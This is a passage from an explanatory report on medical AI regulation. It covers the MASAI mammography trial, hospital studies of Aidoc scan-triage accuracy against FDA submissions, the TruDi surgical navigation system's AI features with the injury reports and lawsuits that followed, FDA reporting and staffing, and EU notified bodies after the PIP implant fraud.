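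In the AI group, Transpara first estimated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The program also supported the radiologists in detecting suspicious findings. Transpara thus influenced how many radiologists read each mammogram, whereas the ImageChecker only added marks after a radiologist had read the film.

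AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Standard screening requires two readings of each mammogram, so the reduction implies that about 88% of mammograms in the AI group had only one. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference, 6.1 versus 5.1 cancers per 1,000, which narrowly missed statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, in that analysis, radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the standard group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

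The final results concern interval cancers, which screening does not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers decided in advance to consider AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in these cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result narrowly met the test, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

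Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. With as many interval cancers as the standard group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%.

Radiologists in the AI group found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have grown by then, so finding them early could have spared women harsher treatment. Others might never have needed treatment. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European expert panel takes as a sign of benefit. Later screening rounds would provide stronger evidence, because if AI had merely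 found cancers earlier, fewer should appear in the AI group's next round.

### Where the Swedish result applies

MASAI provides much better evidence than the studies behind the ImageChecker, because it measured the combined performance of the program and the radiologists on women who had come for screening. A test of Transpara on stored images could not have shown whether radiologists would respond well to it. But because the trial compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from sorting the mammograms and how much from the help in reading them.

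The radiologists worked at four sites in south-west Sweden (Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg), according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). They called back about one woman in 50. In Lehman's American data, radiologists called back about one in 11, and 70% of the mammograms came about a year after the woman's previous one. Gromet said that double reading was not feasible for most American practices because of cost and staffing. A clinic with one reader per mammogram cannot save work by removing a second reader, and it would be comparing AI-supported reading with a different standard from Sweden's.

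*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a British trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using the earlier type of software with two readers working without it. That design can show whether software could replace a second reader, but not whether it makes a single reader more accurate. The FDA's current rule for software that marks mammograms excludes products intended for triage, so it would not cover the sorting that MASAI tested.

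Studies without random assignment have also found more cancers with newer AI programs, and the European panel cites increases of 17% and 18%. These results make it less likely that the Swedish result was a fluke, but they do not show that every product would do as well. The women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the results for interval cancers appeared in January 2026. By the time such results are published, the maker will often have replaced the version of the software that was tested.

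## Emergency scan-reading software measured in hospitals

Emergency software is easier to check than breast-screening software, which takes years to judge because a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening. When a program looks for a broken neck or a bleed in the brain, a radiologist usually reads the same scan within hours, and the hospital can compare the two results. Several hospitals have done this for programs with published FDA summaries.

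Most of these programs do triage. They alert the radiologist to a suspicious scan so that it moves up the queue, but the radiologist still reads every scan. If the program misses a fracture, the radiologist can still find it, though the patient may wait longer. Radiologists may also look less carefully at scans without an alert, as some did with mammograms.

### A neck-fracture program and three hospital studies

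In May 2019 the FDA cleared a version of BriefCase, made by the Israeli company Aidoc, that looks for fractures on CT scans of the neck. Its predicate, the existing device it was compared with for clearance, was Aidoc's program for finding brain bleeds. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *K190896 · Aidoc Medical, Ltd.*, the two programs differed only in the images used to train them, so the claim of accuracy for fractures depended on a new test.

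Aidoc ran the program on 186 stored scans from three sites, about half of them with fractures. Sensitivity was 91.7% (95% confidence interval 82.7% to 96.9%) and specificity was 88.6%, both above the goal of 80%. The interval is consistent with the program flagging 66 of 72 fractures.

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Voter, Larson and colleagues, 2021) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison test of Aidoc's software on 1,904 emergency scans. The software flagged 67 of 122 fractures, a sensitivity of 54.9% (45.7% to 63.9%), which is too far below Aidoc's figure for chance to explain. Specificity was 94.1%, higher than in the submission.

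The study's abstract doesn't give the software version. Another Innolitics record shows that Aidoc later obtained clearance for a modified BriefCase without new clinical data. The 2019 test may therefore have been the main public evidence for whichever version the Wisconsin team used.

In *CT Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Small, Osler and colleagues tested the same product at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts. The software flagged 109 of 143 fractures (76%), with a specificity of 97%. The radiologists who had originally read the scans without it found 93%. The paper also reports a much larger validation by the maker, on about 8,000 scans from 47 sites, which gave a sensitivity of 95.8%. The small size of the 2019 test set is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it overestimated the product's performance.

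The results of a third study were close to those in the submission. In 2,653 scans from November 2020 to March 2021, the software found 88.9% of acute fractures, with a specificity of 99.1%. Aidoc summarises this study on its website, and a company has more reason to publicise good results than bad ones. Still, the method was reasonable, since three radiologists reviewed every alert and every disagreement between the software and the original report.

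Aidoc has since replaced the software tested in all three studies. An FDA summary (2024) gives the new version's sensitivity as 92.1% and its specificity as 92.6%, on 487 scans from six US sites. The sensitivity is almost the same as the 2019 figure, which the old version fell far short of in Wisconsin, so it can't show whether the new version would do better there.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

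The largest recent comparison concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, evaluated two Aidoc programs across 17 facilities of Emory University's health system. One reads scans ordered for a suspected clot, and the other looks for incidental clots on scans ordered for another reason, such as monitoring a cancer.

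| Study | Target | Sensitivity: submission | Sensitivity: hospital | Specificity: submission | Specificity: hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter and colleagues | Neck fractures | 91.7% | 54.9% | 88.6% | 94.1% |
| Small and colleagues | Neck fractures | 91.7% | 76% | 88.6% | 97% |
| Aidoc's summary | Acute neck fractures | 91.7% | 88.9% | 88.6% | 99.1% |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Suspected lung clots | 94.9% | 86.8% | 94.0% | 99.1% |
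| Mansuri and colleagues | Incidental lung clots | 89.7% | 73.5% | 90.1% | 99.8% |

In every row, the software missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms than the submission suggested. Mansuri and colleagues also give the submitted specificity for suspected clots as 90.1%, which would make the improvement in specificity larger. Emory could not confirm that it was running the version Aidoc had submitted, so an update may explain some of the difference.

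Other hospitals have had better results with the incidental-clot program. Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, tested it on scans of 5,042 patients at Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital group in London. They found high sensitivity and specificity, and the software detected 11 clots that the original reports had not recorded. They also list sensitivities of 82.5%, 90.7% and 95.5% from other hospitals, two of which are above the 89.7% in the FDA submission.

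Reviews that pool studies suggest a modest average loss of sensitivity in real use. *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (2025) covers six real-world studies of lung-clot software, in which sensitivity generally exceeded 90%. For brain bleeds, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) estimates that commercial programs lose about 8% of their sensitivity in real use, so a program with 92% sensitivity would fall to about 85%. The Wisconsin result is unusually bad by comparison. But the average is little help to a hospital choosing software, because results vary so much between sites. In the lung-clot review, an estimated 87% of the variation in sensitivity came from real differences between studies rather than chance (I²).

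Some apparent confirmations may not be independent. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026) reports 90.3% sensitivity and 91.9% specificity for a neck-fracture program on scans of 328 patients. The FDA record for the program CINA-CSpine (also on Innolitics) also describes a multinational test on 328 cases. If these are the same scans, the paper reports the submission's test again instead of checking it independently.

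### Why the figures differ

Test sets tend to leave out difficult scans. The test set for the version of BriefCase before the 2024 one excluded scans blurred by movement, scans with severe metal interference and scans from older machines with fewer than 64 detectors. An emergency department can't turn those patients away. Field studies often leave out difficult scans too. Mansuri and colleagues dropped nearly a quarter of the scans for suspected clots because the radiologist had described the image as inadequate or was unsure whether there was a clot. The software might have done worse on those scans.

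The disease itself may also be subtler in ordinary patients. At Emory, sensitivity was 99.3% for clots that straddle the main artery to both lungs and 72.9% for clots in the smallest branches covered. Age mattered too. The program found 89.7% of acute clots and 65.3% of the others, which made up 11.9% of the total:

0.881 × 89.7% + 0.119 × 65.3% = 86.8%

If Emory had tested only acute clots, the program would have scored 89.7%, closing about a third of the gap with the submission. The FDA summary doesn't give the size, position or age of the clots in Aidoc's test set, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the remaining gap also comes from differences in the clots tested.

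Software that detects brain bleeds showed a similar pattern in another Emory study, of 101,944 head scans, which Willemink (2026) describes in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, a blog post for the imaging-data company Segmed. The software was less sensitive to old bleeds and to those under 10 mm, and it found only 72.2% of bleeds in outpatients. In *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*, Ridley (2021) reports that the fracture software in the Wisconsin study missed old fractures disproportionately often. This may explain part of the difference between its results and those of the favourable study on Aidoc's website, which counted only acute fractures. Old fractures are usually less urgent, but the software was designed to flag both kinds.

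Differences between hospitals in scanners and patients are a common explanation for varying accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. The Wisconsin team found no significant link between the software's accuracy and the scanner model. But AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports that an X-ray program found 75% of wrist and hand fractures at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the other two. Patients can also differ within one hospital. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) reports that software found 80.6% of bleeds when doctors had ordered the scan to look for bleeding, and 94.1% when they suspected a blocked artery.

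The software does not analyse every scan. At Lahey it could not process 162 scans, nearly all because they came from outside hospitals without a readable file header, and 35 of those showed fractures. Counting those 35 as missed lowers sensitivity from 76% to 61%. Small and colleagues expected far fewer failures once the system was properly installed, but installation can also introduce errors. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) describes a hospital where the software did not analyse 21% of eligible scans. The software found 21 of the 32 clots on the scans it received. Three more clots were on types of scan that the hospital had not routed to it, so its sensitivity over all scans was 60%.

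The reference standard can raise or lower the software's measured accuracy. Having experts re-read thousands of scans is expensive, so researchers often assume the software and the radiologist are right when they agree. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of 9,954 head scans in which experts re-read only the 447 on which the two disagreed. Suppose radiologists report 100 bleeds and the software flags 90 of them. If both missed another ten, true sensitivity would be 90 out of 110, or 82%, but the measured figure would be 90%.

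Even a few disputed scans can change a study's results. The American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS, 2024) published an earlier abstract on what appear to be the same scans as in the favourable neck-fracture study. The abstract reported that the software detected 90 of 108 fractures (83.3%), while the later version reported 96. At Emory, radiologists could see the alerts while they wrote the reports that later served as the reference standard. An alert may have led them to report a faint clot they would otherwise have missed, which would inflate the software's measured accuracy.

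A last possible explanation is the threshold, the level of suspicion at which a program sends an alert. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses, and every row of the table shows both changes. For neck fractures, the 2024 FDA summary lists 95.5% sensitivity and 86.0% specificity at one setting, and 86.1% sensitivity and 95.1% specificity at another. If the older version behaved similarly, a stricter threshold could explain perhaps ten of the 37 points of sensitivity lost in Wisconsin. It could explain much more of the difference for suspected clots at Emory, where sensitivity was eight points lower and specificity five points higher.

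### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

None of these causes is needed for the share of correct alerts to collapse. For the hypothetical bleeding detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity, that share fell from 90% to about 32% when prevalence fell from half to 5%. At 1% it is only 8.3%, as the counts for two groups of 10,000 scans show:

| | Half the scans are positive | 1% of scans are positive |
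|---|---|---|
| Scans with the condition | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (90% of these) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Scans without the condition | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 500 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 90% | 8.3% |

In the second group, 11 of every 12 alerts are false even though the software works as before, catching nine in ten positives and clearing nine in ten negatives.

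The calculation is quicker with odds. Divide sensitivity by the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) to get the positive likelihood ratio, then multiply it by the odds that a scan is positive:

odds that an alert is correct = odds that a scan is positive × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so when 1% of scans are positive, an alert raises the odds that a scan is positive from 1:99 to 1:11.

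*Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* describes a study of software that checked routine scans of more than 3,000 cancer patients for incidental lung clots. The software had 97.3% sensitivity and 97.7% specificity, but only 1.3% of the patients had a clot, so just 36 of its 104 alerts were correct.

Makers sometimes allow for lower prevalence in their submissions. About 41% of the scans in Aidoc's 2024 test set showed a fracture, so roughly 90% of the alerts in that set must have been correct. The summary gives a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) of 58.1%, which corresponds to a prevalence of about 10%. Prevalence was 6.4% in the Wisconsin study and 4.1% in the favourable one. Small and colleagues measured a positive predictive value of 87%, but calculate that it would drop to 30% at the 1.9% prevalence reported in a trial they cite.

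The share of correct alerts is also a poor guide to how many fractures the software misses. Based on the 2019 submission figures and Wisconsin's prevalence, about 35% of alerts should have been correct, and the hospital observed 38.7%. Someone who tracked only the alerts would have concluded that the software was performing slightly better than expected, even though it missed 55 of 122 fractures.

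Programs that look for several conditions at once produce more false alarms. The journalist Jeff Hall reported in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (November 2026) that the FDA had cleared a program that covers nine. If such a program had 95% specificity for each finding and its errors were independent, it would produce at least one false alert for 37% of patients with none of the nine (1 − 0.95⁹).

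### What a hospital can take from an FDA summary

A good summary is useful to hospitals. Aidoc's 2024 summary lists the scanner makers, image slice thickness, patient ages and alternative thresholds. A hospital can check whether its own scans resemble those in the test, and combine the likelihood ratio (12.5) with its own prevalence to estimate how many alerts will be false.

It can also conclude that the software meets at least the performance goal on scans like the ones tested. That goal was 80% for both neck-fracture submissions. Emory measured 86.8% for suspected lung clots, which would meet an 80% goal but is well below the headline figure. A hospital that plans its staffing around 92% or 95% is relying on an estimate from patients elsewhere.

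The summary can't show how the software will do on the hospital's own mix of old, small and unusual cases, or how many scans will fail to reach it. To find out, the hospital can run the software on past scans before radiologists start using it. Small and colleagues chose scans from before their hospital installed the program, so that its alerts could not have influenced the original readings. The test should use the version and threshold the hospital intends to install and include every eligible scan, with those the software can't process counted separately. Radiologists should settle disagreements between the software and the original readings, and re-read a random sample of the scans both called negative to estimate how many cases both missed.

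The number of positive scans limits what such a test can show. With 100 fractures, a measured sensitivity of 90% is accurate to within about six percentage points. Collecting 100 fractures takes about 2,400 consecutive scans if 4.1% show one. Collecting 100 incidental clots at Emory's rate of 1.2% takes more than 8,000. A small hospital can still catch a serious shortfall. If it has 30 past fractures, software with 92% sensitivity should flag about 28 of them, and software with 55% sensitivity only 16 or 17. But 30 cases are too few to distinguish 95% sensitivity from 87%, so hospitals that want to detect a gap like Emory's may have to pool their scans. The software's accuracy can also change after even a large test.

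Because these programs exist to save time, a hospital also needs to measure waiting times. In its 2019 submission, Aidoc compared how soon the software sent an alert with how soon radiologists normally opened the scan, and calculated an average saving of 54 minutes if radiologists acted on the alert at once. In the study of 9,954 head scans at the University of Alabama, which tested Aidoc's brain-bleed program, reports on scans with a bleed actually took an average of 149.9 minutes with the software and 147.1 minutes without it.

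## A surgical navigation system that added AI

The scan-reading programs relied on AI from the start. The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, had been on sale for about three years before its seller added AI in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received eight reports of problems with TruDi before the change (seven malfunctions and one injury) and at least 100 since. According to the later reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

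The figures are weak evidence that AI made the system more dangerous, because nobody has published the number of operations behind them and the AI features don't calculate where the instrument is.

### How TruDi locates an instrument

The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the arteries that supply it. Before an operation, staff load a CT scan of the patient's head into TruDi. A pad under the head emits a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the computer calculates the tip's position from that current. The surgeon traces the patient's face with a probe so the software can line up the scan with the head. A marker on the scan then shows where the tip is.

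Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2022) states that the system is accurate to within 2 mm and warns that nearby metal can reduce this accuracy. Surgeons are expected to keep checking the instrument's position by their usual methods.

Acclarent, then a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched TruDi in the United States in 2018, and surgeons first used it that April, according to the trade magazine MPO (2018). In September 2021 the company announced two AI features. According to Acclarent (2021), TruSeg outlines structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan and warns the surgeon when an instrument approaches them, and TruPath plots the shortest path to a target without crossing bone.

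A tracking error differs from an AI error. If the marker is 3 mm away from the real tip, the likely cause is the magnetic tracking, the alignment of the scan or the display. If TruSeg draws the edge of the brain 3 mm too far away, the warning can come too late even when the marker is correct. In most of the reported injuries, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, which sounds more like a tracking error. That makes the AI less likely to be the main cause but doesn't rule it out. A surgeon who relies on TruSeg's warnings may check the instrument's position less often, and new code can interfere with older code on the same computer.

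### Two strokes and two lawsuits

Two of the patients had strokes after an injury to a carotid artery, and both sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023, both times using a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's own records, he had no idea he was near the artery. Reuters could not see those records, which are under a protective order, and could not verify the allegations in either suit.

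Fernihough's suit also challenges the decision to add AI. It alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. The 80% figure is hard to interpret, even if the allegation is true. It could mean that TruSeg found 80% of the structures it looked for, which would leave many structures without a warning. It could also mean that its outlines overlapped an expert's by 80%, which might be adequate for a large structure but poor for a thin one.

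The surgeon had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. The FDA's file on the January 2020 clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, lists Acclarent as the distributor and Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer.

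Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any alleged injury. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026. *Integra LifeSciences to Highlight ENT and Instruments Portfolios* (Ortho Spine News, 2026) reports that Integra was preparing that October to promote its ear, nose and throat products at a surgeons' annual meeting.

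### From eight reports to a hundred

The period before the AI launch lasted about 41 months and the period after it about 50, so the number of reports per month rose roughly tenfold. Chance can't explain an increase that large. If the reports are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to 21. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × reports per problem

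If surgeons performed five times as many operations per month after the launch, and each problem led to twice as many reports, the tenfold increase in reports could have occurred without TruDi becoming any less safe.

Use of TruDi probably grew. It was a new product in 2018, with its first operations at two facilities, and American hospitals postponed much non-urgent surgery in 2020. The kind of surgery may have changed too. The January 2020 clearance extended TruDi from sinus procedures to operations at the base of the skull, where a small error can damage the brain's lining. If surgeons took up this new use gradually, the later period would include more of these riskier operations.

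Reporting can change as well. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and a new owner may apply different rules about what to report. Lawsuits can also prompt reports. The count ended before the Reuters investigation was published, so publicity from the article could not have affected it, but it could affect later counts. Morgan & Morgan's *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits*, a law firm's web page, invites inquiries even from patients who are unsure whether TruDi was to blame. It also mentions misplaced implants, which is odd because TruDi guides instruments through the sinuses.

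A software fault unrelated to AI could explain some of the reports. In September 2023 Acclarent warned hospitals that software version 2.3.1 displayed the tips of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. The company said this could cause a leak of the fluid around the brain, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists 141 units, gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI. Both lawsuits concern balloon procedures, so the curette fault doesn't obviously explain the strokes. But a software change in this period did cause the kind of location error that most of the injury reports describe.

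The FDA also lists Class II recalls of navigation devices by Acclarent or Integra in December 2021, August 2024 and November 2025. Someone studying the reports would need to separate the effects of the fault behind each recall from those of the AI features.

### Data that could settle the question

Integra or the hospitals would first need to count operations by month, software version and type of surgery. They would also need to know whether the surgeon used TruSeg or TruPath in each operation. The manual describes both as steps in planning, so having the software installed doesn't mean a surgeon used them.

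Researchers could then compare injuries per 1,000 operations with and without the AI features on the same software version, which would remove the effect of other changes made in the same update. Surgeons might use the features more often in difficult cases, so researchers would need to adjust for difficulty or assign the features at random. Figures for rival navigation systems would show whether reports had risen across the field. *TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* gives an unofficial tally of 1,199 malfunction reports for devices of this type from all makers, but that number is of little use without each maker's sales.

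Serious injuries are rare, so the study would have to be large. Suppose they occur in one operation in 1,000 without the AI features and two in 1,000 with them. Researchers would need about 23,500 operations in each group, or 47,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hospitals used 141 systems 200 times a year each, they would reach that total in less than two years.

To investigate an individual injury, someone could rerun TruSeg on the patient's scan and compare its outlines with an expert's. Checking the tracking would require a record of where the system had displayed the instrument. According to the file for the July 2023 clearance, also on Innolitics, version 2 of TruDi could not archive patient data and version 3 can, so hospitals may have kept little data from earlier operations, including those in the two lawsuits.

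### How a maker changes a cleared device

A company that wants to change a cleared device must first decide whether the change needs a new 510(k). It does if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The FDA refers companies to two guidance documents on this decision, one specifically about software. If the company concludes that it doesn't need a new clearance, it records its reasons in an internal document, often called a letter to file, and can start selling the changed device. The FDA may see the document during an inspection, but doesn't review it before the changed device goes on sale.

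This saves reviewers from assessing every corrected typo and security patch, but it leaves the first judgement about a riskier change to the company that wants to make it. With TruSeg, a company could argue that the intended use and tracking method had stayed the same, and that surgeons could still ignore the warnings. A reviewer might reply that surgeons would come to depend on the warnings, so a missing one could cause serious harm.

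If the change needs clearance, the maker files a new 510(k) and usually names its own earlier version as the predicate. The FDA offers a faster review, called a Special 510(k), for some changes to a maker's own device.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission for specified changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass and the risks, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. For TruSeg, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the network on more scans, provided that the maker tested each new version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and that the outlines were at least as accurate as before for every structure. If an update passed, the maker could release it without filing another 510(k). A change outside the plan would have to go through the usual process.

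Such a plan gives the FDA a say in how a maker tests its updates, which an internal decision does not. But tests on stored scans are no more reliable for an update than for a new product, so the plan would also need checks in actual use.

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, more than a year after Acclarent launched the AI features. In February 2026 the FDA authorised a plan for a different product, Biosense Webster's Carto 3 heart navigation system, when it cleared a new version.

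### The route TruDi took

The FDA cleared three versions of the TruDi system, all without clinical data. The Innolitics record for the first describes bench tests and simulated procedures on cadavers. The files for the later versions include the average errors in location:

| | First version | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | March 2018 | January 2020 | July 2023 |
| Error in bench tests | 0.55 mm | 0.55 mm | 0.55 mm |
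| Error in simulated use | 0.63 mm | 1.1 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Clinical data | None | None | None |

Acclarent launched the AI features between the second and third clearances, most likely after deciding internally that they didn't need a new 510(k). The March 2022 manual, for software version 2.3, covers both features, and the FDA's recall record links version 2.3.1 to the January 2020 clearance. Acclarent's decision is inferred, because internal decisions are not public. The January 2020 submission may instead have covered the features without mentioning them in its public summary.

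The FDA granted the July 2023 clearance, a Special 510(k), in 28 days, according to 510k Database's *K231862*. The public summary lists hardware changes, the archiving of patient data, and two software enhancements to version 2: manual editing of TruDi's outlines and a three-dimensional view of the path to a target. This suggests Acclarent treated automatic outlining and path plotting as existing features of version 2. The summary doesn't mention machine learning or a change control plan, and none of the tests it describes measured how accurately TruSeg outlined anatomy.

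If FDA reviewers had not assessed TruSeg in 2021, the comparison two years later gave them little reason to do so. A feature that a company adds by internal decision can become part of the predicate for its next clearance. The full submission may have contained more than the public summary, since such summaries leave out most of what makers send to the FDA.

The table also shows how small losses in accuracy can build up. The error in simulated use nearly doubled between the first version and the third, although the tests may have differed and every result was well within the 2 mm limit. For version 2, Acclarent also cited a predicate made by the German company Fiagon, which had an error of 1.79 mm, so version 2 was less accurate than one of its predicates and more accurate than the other.

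None of the three clearances appears in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list that the studies of AI recalls relied on. The agency compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so the list can omit a device that gained AI after clearance. It does include a rival system for ear, nose and throat surgery made by Brainlab. Researchers who start from the list would miss the TruDi recall, even though Acclarent had advertised TruDi as the first system of its kind to use AI.

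### Adverse event reports on other AI devices

The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

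Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. Of these reports, 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The figures probably exclude reports about TruDi, because its clearances are not on the list.

The 115 software-related reports on all the listed devices in nearly five years are too few to be a realistic count of AI errors. In the Wisconsin hospital study, a single program missed 55 neck fractures in 1,904 scans, almost half that number. Most such misses would never lead to a report, and they seldom lead to a recall.

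The definition of a malfunction also fits AI poorly. A device malfunctions if it fails to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. An infusion pump that stops has malfunctioned. But a program with a stated sensitivity of 92% is expected to miss about eight of every 100 positive cases, so a single miss doesn't show that anything is wrong. A fall in sensitivity to 75% would matter a lot, but a hospital can only detect it by counting both hits and misses. MAUDE receives reports of individual failures, with no record of the cases the program got right.

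Medtronic's heart monitors show how hard it can be to interpret even a single report. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors, which use AI to sort heart rhythms, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one such event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. Medtronic's own literature also says that the AI can misclassify real abnormalities. An outsider can't tell from the reports whether Medtronic's explanation is right, and the company would not fully explain what happened in each case.

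Reports can still alert regulators to a fault that nobody thought to test for. In June 2025 someone reported that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, was mislabelling fetal structures. The report mentioned no harm, and Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. An engineer could investigate the claim by running the program on the same images. But a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe, since about half of the recalled AI devices in Ren and colleagues' study had no matching report.

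### Fewer AI specialists at the FDA

Reviewers need to understand the software to judge such reports and the submissions that precede them. The FDA began hiring more AI scientists in about 2022, many of them for a unit that specialises in imaging and software. These scientists tested devices' AI models in varied clinical situations to try to make them fail, and checked whether accuracy declined over time. By early 2025 the unit had about 40 people.

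Then about 15 of the 40 were laid off or chose to leave during the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign, current and former staff told Reuters. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled. The US health department said it was still recruiting specialists in AI and digital health.

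The cuts came too late to affect TruDi's clearances, the last of which was in 2023. They could make it harder for the FDA to notice when a 510(k) comparison leaves an AI feature unexamined, as the TruDi summary did. But even a larger staff couldn't assess a change that the maker handles internally and never submits.

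## European certificates, from breast implants to the AI Act

European regulators check a device's maker as well as the device, so they could in principle catch changes that the maker never submits for review. Most medical devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. Much of the assessment covers the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, producing, testing and correcting its products.

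The EU used the same model for parts of its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), so the record of these certificates matters outside medicine too. Their best-known failure involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

### What PIP's certificate covered

From 2001, PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. It sold hundreds of thousands of implants before the fraud came to light in 2010. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed PIP since before the fraud began. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

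Under the directive then in force, the notified body had to inspect the factory and judge whether the documented quality system would produce implants that met the legal requirements. If the system followed the relevant European standards, the notified body had to presume it was adequate. Later visits were meant to check that PIP kept to the system. In September 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, its highest risk class, so the notified body also had to examine the design file.

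That stricter review came two years into the fraud and did not expose it. A design file describes the product a company intends to make, and the gel described in PIP's file was acceptable. To find out what was in the implants, somebody had to test them or compare PIP's purchases with its output. If half the implants contained the wrong gel, a laboratory testing five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.5⁵).

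French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff had hidden the evidence from TÜV Rheinland, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

### The duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that the purpose of a notified body's work was not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing.

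Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required. The EU court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that the directive did not generally oblige them to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. Once they had evidence that a device might not comply, however, they had to take every step necessary to meet their obligations, which the EU court called "a duty to be alert".

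The ruling left compensation to national law, and national courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in another case in 2021.

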